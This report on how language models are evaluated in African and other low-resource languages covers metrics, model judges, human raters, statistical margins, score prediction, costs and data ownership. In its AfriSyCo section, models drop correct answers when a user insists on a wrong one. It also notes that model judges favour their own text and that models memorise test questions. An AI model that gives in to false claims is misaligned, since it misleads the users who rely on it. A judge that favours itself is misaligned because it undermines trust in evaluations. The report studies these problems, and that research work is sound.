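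Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, therefore collected more than 63,000 ratings of translations into 13 African languages. The translations came from six systems, including Google Translate, NLLB-200 and GPT-4o, so the metric could learn from both good and bad ones. Training works as follows:

1. Speakers mark the errors in a translation and rate it from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by their spread, so that a strict rater and a lenient one count alike.
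3. A language model turns the original sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers.
4. A small network predicts the rating from these numbers, and training reduces the average squared error of its predictions.

A second version, SSA-COMET-QE, works without a reference, which matters in languages where nobody has written one.

SSA-COMET follows human ratings much more closely than AfriCOMET does. Its average correlation with them is also higher than GPT-4o's or Claude 3.7's and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it is a far smaller model.

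One step in preparing the data weakens these results. Li and colleagues removed translations that people had rated in the top fifth but chrF had placed in the bottom fifth, and the reverse. This probably removed some careless ratings, but it would also have removed any correct translation that looked nothing like the reference, and recognising such translations is the main reason to use a learned metric.

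For AfriqueLLM, Yu and colleagues replaced chrF++ with SSA-COMET, so their translation scores can't be compared with AfroBench's. They also used SSA-COMET to choose some of their training sentences. A model trained on sentences that one metric rates highly may score well on that metric without translating better. The effect seems to have been small here, since adding the chosen sentences, along with code and mathematics, raised Gemma 3 12B's score only from 65.8 to 65.9.

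### Model judges

Learned metrics of this kind grade translations. For letters, advice and explanations, researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In the Wolof study, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 450 Wolof answers, and three speakers accepted 95% of its scores. They accepted 99% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

These figures are probably too favourable because the speakers saw the judge's score and said whether they agreed. It's easier to accept a reasonable-looking score than to arrive at the same one independently. Lecorvé and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare models.

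Uzor and colleagues used a stricter design, in which the linguist and the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, each graded the same 1,238 answers from 0 to 2. They measured agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version they used gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.83 for language quality but below 0.12 for cultural accuracy, where the judge was consistently too lenient. The judge's scores for whether the answer suited the situation averaged 0.8 points higher than the linguist's.

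The strong result for language quality covers easy cases. About a third of the answers were to English questions, and many of the Igbo answers from the smallest models were endless repetition or nonsense, which any judge can spot. The weak result for accuracy depends on a single linguist, and Uzor and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the judge's mistakes from the linguist's strictness.

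Other studies suggest that judges do better when the decision is simple and the language has more text:

- In a study of social bias, *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and a Swahili speaker agreed 95% of the time on whether English and Swahili answers meant the same. The judge missed that *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness") is harsher than "they're still learning".
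- *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) asked judges only whether a model had agreed to write misinformation. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but less often in Igbo.
- For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers and GPT-5.2 graded 100 language lessons in ten African languages. The people mostly gave higher scores, and the differences were larger in Yoruba and Zulu.

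The judge was too strict in the last study but too lenient in the Igbo study, so researchers can't correct for a judge's bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Consistency across languages

A language model used as a judge should give the same answer the same grade in any language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with parallel reference answers in up to 18 languages. They used five judges and 25 languages in all, including Czech, Romanian, Russian, Ukrainian and Swahili. Average agreement between languages was low, with a kappa of about 0.3, which they take to mean that judges are not yet reliable outside English.

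Kappa is a poor measure for this design. Every answer was a reference answer, so a good judge should call all of them correct, which makes chance agreement very high. If a judge calls a share *p* of the answers correct, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². The last column of the table shows how often the judge gave the same verdict in two languages, calculated from kappa using this formula.

| Judge and task | Called correct (%) | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages (%) |
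|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answers to reading questions | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3, mathematics | 64.3 | 0.10 | 59 |

GPT-3.5 was much more consistent than GPT-4o but has a far lower kappa. Llama's result is a real failure, since chance agreement there is 54%. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports the same weakness of kappa in its own data.

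Testing judges only on correct answers also can't show whether they notice mistakes in Swahili or Ukrainian, because a judge that called every answer correct would get a perfect score.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested four open models as judges in 27 languages, 20 of them African. When they translated the grading instructions from English into Yoruba, Aya Expanse's average score for the same answers fell by 2.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while Gemma 3's rose by 0.76. Speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad wording may explain part of these changes. The judges also scored translations that Li and colleagues' raters had graded, and their scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.22 to 0.46.

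In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) used GPT-5 mini to grade customer-support conversations written by six models. For Estonian, translating the instructions changed the scores by less than 0.05. The study's main finding is that GPT-5 mini ranked the models similarly in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian for grammar and fluency, but not for coherence. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian for coherence, but this does not match its own table of average scores, where the six models come in nearly the same order in both languages and the correlation is about 0.8.

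### A judge that is weak in the language

The languages with the fewest human graders are also the ones in which models are weakest, so a judge there may fail to see the mistakes it is supposed to count. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers is good. The judge accepts a share *s* of the good answers and wrongly accepts a share *m* of the bad ones. The model's score is then

a × s + (1 − a) × m

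In this invented example, a model gives good answers 90% of the time in English and 60% in Wolof. The judge accepts 95% of good answers in both languages, but it also accepts 10% of bad answers in English and 60% in Wolof.

| Language | Good answers | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 86.5% |
| Wolof | 60% | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81.0% |
| Gap | 30 points | 5.5 points |

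The judge's weakness hides most of the language gap, so a developer who relied on these scores would conclude that the model works almost as well in Wolof as in English.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Few models handle Wolof or Igbo at all, and those that do may make similar mistakes because they were trained on much the same small body of text. Judges also tend to favour text they wrote, so Uzor and colleagues excluded Gemini's answers when Gemini was the judge. In the Wolof study, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

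Having people check a sample of a model judge's grades helps show whether the judge is reliable, but only in the languages they check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or known right answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. In one paper, a judge graded dialogues in five languages after being checked only in English. Eight papers have no such check, including one in which three models graded answers in Yoruba.

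### People who grade

Learned metrics and judges are both measured against human ratings, so the quality of those ratings limits how far either can be trusted. For each language, Li and colleagues looked for bilingual native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and gave them a trial of 22 translations. Two of the 22 were repeats, to check whether candidates gave the same translation the same score twice. The team also rejected candidates who scored a translation below 80 without marking any error in it. They chose two people per language, who each graded half of the translations, plus 300 that both graded.

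The two raters' agreement on those 300 limits how well a metric can appear to perform. If both are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, even a perfect metric can't be expected to exceed a correlation of

√(correlation between the two raters)

with one rater's scores. The table shows this limit for eight languages.

| Language | Correlation between raters | Limit for a perfect metric |
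|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Kikuyu | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Amharic | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Wolof | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Yoruba | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Hausa | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Igbo | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Zulu | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Zulu translations were generally good, so the low agreement figure doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were careless. When two people rate almost everything highly, their agreement depends on small differences in quality. Li and colleagues left Zulu, Igbo and Lingala out of the test set because of low agreement, so SSA-COMET's published performance does not cover those languages.

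Raters also disagree in languages with a strong written standard. Three Estonian speakers read 100 of the customer-support conversations, and their kappa was 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. Their comments were more informative than their scores. They found the conversations logical but unnatural, with an overly formal tone and phrases that seemed translated from English.

Differences in dialect and spelling make it harder for raters to agree. A rater may mark down an unfamiliar regional word or a loanword that other speakers use every day, and university graduates may judge loanwords differently from people who never studied the language at school. The Igbo test is written in the standard variety, which is linked to Imo State. Its questions also cover customs in Ebonyi State, where people speak a less documented dialect, so one linguist can't represent both varieties. The survey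 of model judges recommends that researchers state who their raters were and which dialects those raters know.

Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one. In the Wolof study, twelve speakers saw answers from two unnamed models and chose the better one, on 100 examples from each of nine tasks. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess, in which

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

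| Model | Overall | Correctness | Quality of Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1112 | 1104 | 1066 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1093 | 1082 | 1062 |
| Orange's 8-billion-parameter model | 1051 | 1035 | 1058 |
| Oolel, an earlier Wolof model | 1002 | 994 | 1038 |
| Qwen 3 8B, the base of Orange's model | 742 | 785 | 777 |

A speaker would prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash to Orange's model about 59% of the time overall, but only 51% when judging the quality of the Wolof. Orange's further training clearly worked, since its model would beat the original Qwen about 86% of the time. The voters were Orange employees, who could have favoured the company's model, but they did not know which model had written each answer.

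Oolel's automatic score for writing Wolof was slightly higher than that of Orange's model (0.31 against 0.28), but people preferred Orange's model in the vote. Gemini, which was also the judge, came first in both the automatic scores and the vote, so its high scores can't come only from favouring its own answers.

### Keeping a right answer under pressure

Evaluations usually grade a model's first reply, but users argue back. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested whether models keep a right answer when the user insists on a wrong one. The test counts only cases where the model first answered correctly, so it measures behaviour rather than knowledge.

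Researchers put 100 questions from AfriMMLU to seven small open models in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. The models gave 1,415 right answers. After each one, the user sent three follow-up messages in the same language, insisting that a particular wrong option was correct. The model switched to that option at least once in 68% of cases, compared with 15% when the user only asked the question again.

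To find out what caused the switching, the researchers wrote English follow-ups that varied whether the user called the wrong option possible or correct, and whether the user asked the model to check for itself. The table shows how often the model immediately chose the wrong option.

| User's message | No request to check (%) | Request to check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong option is possible | 54.1 | 26.8 |
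| The wrong option is correct | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Asking the model to check helped a great deal when the user was tentative, but much less when the user sounded certain. Models were no better at resisting false claims than true ones. When a model's first answer was wrong, a confident user moved it towards the right option about as strongly as towards another wrong one.

Lucky guesses don't explain the effect of confident wording, though many of the right answers may have been guesses, which a model would probably change more easily. Only 611 of the 1,415 right answers were still right after Awuni and colleagues reordered the options, but confident wording had a slightly larger effect in those 611 cases, 35 points compared with 30 overall.

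The size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. Paraphrasing one Twi message reduced Qwen 3 8B's switching from 71% to 4%. Speakers can also find small changes hard to judge. Two reviewers agreed on whether the wording needed changing for only two of six Yoruba messages. The test has no English questions, so it can't show whether models give in more easily in African languages than in English.

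### Real users

Even a well-run rating study uses questions that researchers chose. Real users mix languages, leave out details, spell words as they say them and ask about things that no test writer thought of. Their questions also show what people use the model for. A shop assistant and a nurse may both want help in Wolof, but a mistake matters much more for the nurse.

In the Wolof study, Orange's recorded customer-service conversations come closest to a test with real users. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.57 on IrokoBench's knowledge questions in Wolof, 0.32 at identifying how a real customer's case had ended, and about 0.07 at labelling the customer's feelings. The other commercial models were just as weak at labelling feelings, so unclear labels may be part of the reason. Even so, scores on knowledge questions appear to be a poor guide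 to how well a model would handle customer service.

A study of users can also record whether people understood the answer, acted on it or had to ask someone else, which scores for the text alone don't include. Orange is now piloting the Wolof models in its customer service, and this could produce such evidence if the company counts how many cases staff have to take over.

Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena reach more people. Visitors ask their own questions and choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The overall ranking mostly reflects the languages with the most voters, so judging a model in Hausa or Belarusian from these votes requires counting the votes in each language separately. Voters can also prefer an answer because it is fluent, which is a risk in health or law, where the person asking often can't tell whether the answer is true.

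People choose whether to use a chatbot, and this biases evidence from real users. Suppose 100 Wolof speakers try a chatbot, and it works well for 40 of them. A month later, 36 of those 40 still use it, but only 12 of the other 60 do. A survey of current users would then find that it works well for 36 out of 48, or 75%, even though it worked well for only 40% of those who tried it.

The people who stop using a tool are likely to include those with the least common dialects and spellings. Others never try it because they have no smartphone, can't read the language they speak or already expect to have to write in English or French. A study can reduce the first problem by following everyone who tried the tool, including those who stopped. To reduce the second, researchers have to recruit people who don't use chatbots at all.

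## Sample sizes, untested languages and costs

Every score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. A gap between a model's scores in two languages means little if a different set of questions could easily have removed it, so a test needs enough questions to make that unlikely. Each question costs money, which limits how many languages can have a test.

### The margin of error

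Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of such draws, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on the whole pool. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, so the margin of error is 3.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

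| Test | Questions | Margin for a score of 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uhura-Eval, Amharic | 77 | 8.9 |
| Global PIQA, speaker-written | 100 | 7.8 |
| AfriMGSM | 250 | 5.0 |
| AfriMMLU | 500 | 3.5 |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 2.0 |

The formula is unreliable for the smallest of these tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that it usually makes the margin far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets all 100 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, puts the model's true score between 96.3% and 100%.

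None of these margins covers bad translations. A thousand mistranslated questions would give a very precise wrong answer.

### Why parallel questions help

Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions in English and Yoruba, with these results:

| | Right in Yoruba | Wrong in Yoruba | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 380 | 60 | 440 |
| Wrong in English | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

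The scores are 88% and 80%, a gap of 8 points. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would combine the errors of both scores:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 2.3 points

That gives a margin of 4.5 points. But the questions are the same, and one that is hard in English is usually hard in Yoruba too. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the two results question by question. The difference is +1 for the 60 questions the model got right only in English, −1 for the 20 it got right only in Yoruba, and 0 for the other 420. The average difference is 40/500 = 0.08, which is the gap again. The variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average:

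80/500 − 0.08² = 0.1536

The standard error is therefore √(0.1536 / 500), or 1.75 points, and the margin of error is 3.4 points. Two unrelated sets of questions would need about 865 questions each to give the same margin of error.

Detecting small gaps still requires large tests. If the model's results differed between the languages on 16% of questions, as they do here, researchers would need about 680 paired questions to bring the margin of error on a 3-point gap down to 3 points. With that many questions, they would still miss a true 3-point gap about half the time. They would need roughly 1,400 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

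Pairing requires the result for every question. Companies mostly publish only totals, so outsiders who compare two of their scores have to use the wider margin.

A model's answers to the same question also vary, and repeating the test reduces this part of the error. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third. More repeats could cut it by at most two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging over repeated answers in paired comparisons can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

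### Related questions count for less

A test can have many problems and still give an imprecise score if the problems are too similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from templates, in which software changes the names and numbers. A small model's score varied between sets by 2.7 points (one standard deviation) when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when each set contained ten versions each of ten templates. A model that can solve one version can usually solve the others, so the extra versions add little information.

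Survey researchers have long used a formula for this. If each source supplies *m* questions and the results within a source have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74. With ten versions per template, the factor is then 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

The same thing happens when researchers average one test over many languages. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated the questions as unrelated and 1.62 when he allowed for the repetition, so the average is only about as precise as one from 700 unrelated questions. Adding an eleventh language would help measure performance in that language but would do little to make the overall average more precise.

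### Predicting scores in untested languages

Most languages don't have even a small test. Researchers have tried to predict scores for these languages from the amount of text in the language, its similarity to tested languages, its script, or how well models translate into it.

For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues put 100 mathematics templates into 15 languages, including Estonian, Russian and Ukrainian, and tested 46 versions of open models. They fitted a formula for the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), using the model's size, whether it reasons before answering, the number of web pages in the language and the language's grammatical distance from English. To test the formula, they left out each language in turn, refitted the formula on the other 14 and predicted the scores for the language left out.

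| Information used for the left-out language | Average error for one model (points) | Average error for the mean of all models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's average in other languages | about 10 | about 9 |
| Web pages and grammar | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| The same, plus 1 template in the language | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| The same, plus 10 templates | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| The same, plus 20 templates | 2.7 | 1.4 |

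A single template made the predictions worse, because the result on one problem is mostly noise. Ten templates clearly improved them, so a very small test can be useful alongside a prediction even if it is too small to use alone.

The amount of web text in a language was the most useful predictor of a model's score. If a mid-sized model scores 80% in one language, the formula predicts about 62% in a language with similar grammar and a tenth as many web pages, and about 40% in one with a hundredth as many. Adding the language's script to the formula did not improve the fit, but 15 languages are too few to rule out an effect.

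The formula predicts how hard a language is better than it predicts which models will fail in it. It accounts for 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how individual models depart from that pattern. Several large models fell far below their predictions in Estonian, which a buyer choosing a model for that language would need to know. Olmo 3.1 32B scored 19% in Estonian, compared with an average of 73% outside English.

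#### Using published results

*Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads research papers and estimates a model's missing score from the results it finds. The researchers hid some papers from the system and compared its estimates with the scores in those papers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average error was 9.0 points when the system had results for the same family of models in a related language, and 11.7 when it had them only for distant languages. The average error was 20 points for mathematics and about 5 for summarising.

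The system was much worse at identifying which model or language would do best. It was right 22% of the time overall, and 14% of the time when its only evidence came from distant languages. Mittal and colleagues say such estimates can help set priorities but should not replace testing when the stakes are high.

#### Using translation scores

Translation tests cover far more languages than tests of knowledge or reasoning, so they are an obvious substitute. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' translation scores with their results on nine other tests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the median correlation across languages was between 0.87 and 0.91 when learned metrics were used to score the translations. With all metrics combined, the correlation was weaker for the mathematics test MGSM (0.72) and for INCLUDE,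 which uses local exams (0.62).

The strongest results are partly due to the tests themselves. The correlation with Belebele reached 0.94 over 115 languages, but Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, which is also one of the translation sets. Some other correlations were calculated from as few as three languages. The correlation between AfriXNLI and SSA-COMET scores was only about 0.4 on two of the three translation sets.

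A high correlation also doesn't show how many points a prediction will be off by. Issaka and colleagues suggest using translation to screen many languages cheaply, then running proper tests where they are most needed. The lists in *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) show how many languages screening could cover. FLORES+, the successor to FLORES-200, covers 212 languages, and a test in which models sort Bible verses by topic covers 1,507. But sorting by topic is one of the easiest tasks for a model, and the Bible is among the texts it is most likely to have seen in a small language.

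#### Languages unlike those tested

Predictions are weakest for the languages where they would be most useful. The 15 languages in Enevoldsen and colleagues' study include none from sub-Saharan Africa. A prediction for Wolof would have to assume that the relationship between the amount of web text and scores still holds for a language with much less web text than any for which it has been checked.

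Software often mislabels web pages in small languages, and a smaller share of what it finds is usable text than in larger languages. Learned translation metrics have been trained on few or no human ratings in these languages. The tested languages are also not chosen at random, and Choenni and colleagues found that the usual selection makes models look better in low-resource languages than they are.

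GPT-4o's AfriMMLU scores for Ewe and Lingala differ by 27 points, although the two languages have similar amounts of web text, so errors in predicted scores could be that large. An average error of 6 points on a set of mostly European and Asian languages is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error for Ewe.

### Which languages to test first

Choosing languages by number of speakers seems fairest and would favour Kikuyu and Umbundu over Kashubian, although speaker numbers are uncertain and don't measure how many people could use another language instead. Most Kashubian speakers can ask a chatbot in Polish, while many speakers of a large African language have no second language in which models work well.

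Choosing test languages by family helps predict how well models work in the untested ones, because predictions from a related language are more accurate. In Eastern Europe, this favours testing Romani over Kashubian or Rusyn. Kashubian is close to Polish, and Rusyn to Ukrainian, but Romani is an Indo-Aryan language, like Hindi, and has no close relative among the region's tested languages.

Expected use points to languages in which someone is about to launch a service. The risk of harm also takes into account how often the model will be wrong and how much that matters. As a rough guide,

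expected wrong answers = questions asked × share answered wrongly

If a model answers 100,000 health questions a month in one language and gets 10% wrong, it gives 10,000 wrong answers. If it answers 20,000 in another language and gets 60% wrong, it gives 12,000 wrong answers, even though the second language has only a fifth of the use. Error rates are unknown before testing, so rough predictions of them are useful here.

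Azime and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in their readiness ranking for AI safety tests. It favours languages in which models already do well, and languages of countries with a national AI policy. They put every language missing from FLORES-200, except Nigerian Pidgin, in the lowest group, "foundational support needed". The ranking is a sensible way to find languages in which a test is feasible now, but it is a misleading guide to where safety testing matters most, because it puts the languages in which models are weakest last.

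A company launching a health service should consider the risk of harm first when choosing which languages to test. A research group trying to learn about as many languages as possible would do better to spread its tests across language families.

### What a question costs

*Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually detailed prices for translating two tests into eight African languages, including Amharic, Bambara, Igbo and Shona. Freelancers translated Winogrande's everyday sentences, and a professional firm translated three medical sections of MMLU.

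| | Winogrande, freelancers | Medical questions, firm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per language | 3,674 | 688 |
| Average words per question | 20 | 39 |
| Price per word | 2.4 cents | about 5 cents |
| Price per question | $0.48 | about $2 |

The medical questions cost four times as much, about half because they are longer and half because the firm charged more per word. The freelancers' price covers only the first translation. Another person then checked and corrected each translation, and two more people rated the corrected version.

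At $2 a question, a 500-question test costs about $1,000 per language, or $50,000 for 50 languages. That is little for an AI company, but it excludes the cost of recruiting translators, settling on spellings and checking the work. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) had only one person per language for its 500 questions in Latvian and Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast. The Latvian speaker corrected a machine translation, and the Giriama coordinator also worked as the translator.

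Prices for newly written questions are harder to find, partly because many writers work for co-authorship instead of money, as they did for *Global PIQA*. Alhanai and colleagues paid their freelancers more than $7.30 an hour, the average wage in South Africa. As a rough estimate, if writing and checking a question took an hour, 500 questions would cost at least $3,650 at that rate, several times the price of translation. Estonian and Ukrainian researchers avoided most of this cost by using exams that their governments had already paid people to write.

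*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* used volunteer translators with higher education and technical skills, but few languages have many such people with time to spare. *Uhura* (2024), the set of African-language tests that OpenAI used for GPT-4o, paid professional translators more than the local living wage.

### Who pays

Charities and technology companies pay for much of the work on African languages. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), lists just under $5 million over 40 months for language models and tools. Two Gates Foundation employees helped write *Bridging the Gap*.

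The largest recent funding call is LINGUA Africa, which the Masakhane African Languages Hub runs with Microsoft, Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus up to $400,000 in cloud computing credits. According to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, the 26 winning projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages in 47 countries. These include Krio in Sierra Leone, Awngi in Ethiopia, and Tjwao and Doma in southern Africa, which the main tests leave out.

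Health is the most common theme, and ten of the 26 project titles mention health or medicine. Others deal with farming or access to justice, so the programme is choosing languages partly based on expected use and risk.

It is less clear how much LINGUA Africa will do for testing. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants* lists three funding categories, and benchmarks are only part of one. No project title mentions a benchmark. Most of the projects will collect speech and text or build tools, and they could set aside some of the new data for testing at little extra cost. The announcement reports over 800 applications, so a lack of money seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of interest.

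Microsoft and Google also sell the models that such tests would measure. This is a good reason for someone else to choose the questions and publish the scores, though it doesn't make the data unreliable.

### Open and private tests

Anyone can inspect an open test, which is how volunteers found the Hausa mistakes in FLORES-200 and how Peter and colleagues were able to repair MGSM. However, published questions can end up in training data. A private test reduces that risk, but outsiders have to trust its owner about the quality of the questions, which is hard in a language where even published translations have turned out to be poor. The questions also don't stay fully private, since testing a company's closed model normally means sending them to the company.

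One compromise is to publish half of the questions and keep the rest private. A model that does much better on the public half has probably memorised some of it. But with 250 questions in each half and scores around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is 7 points, so the comparison would detect only heavy memorisation.

Testers can also generate new problems from templates. Enevoldsen and colleagues released software that does this for their own problems, so a tester can use numbers no model has seen. Models scored 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the originals. Memorisation could explain this, though the new versions may be harder. A model can still memorise the pattern of a template, and templates don't help with a question about a Yoruba proverb.

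### Who owns the data

Funders tend to require free release of the data. Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call*, a separate programme that pays up to $50,000 for data collection, requires fully open licences. Alhanai and colleagues released their translations under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them, including companies that sell models.

The objection is that speakers give up control of their own language data. A company can turn recordings of farmers or nurses into a paid product without owing the speakers anything. If a community organisation owns the data, it can charge commercial users and refuse uses it dislikes. However, a developer who has to negotiate fifty separate agreements may leave those languages out.

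It is probably better to release a test of a few hundred questions for free, because it is of little use as training data and does the most good when every developer uses it. The case for community ownership is much stronger for large collections of speech, especially recordings about people's health. A community could also keep its own private test and charge companies to have their models tested on it, which would keep the questions out of training data for longer.
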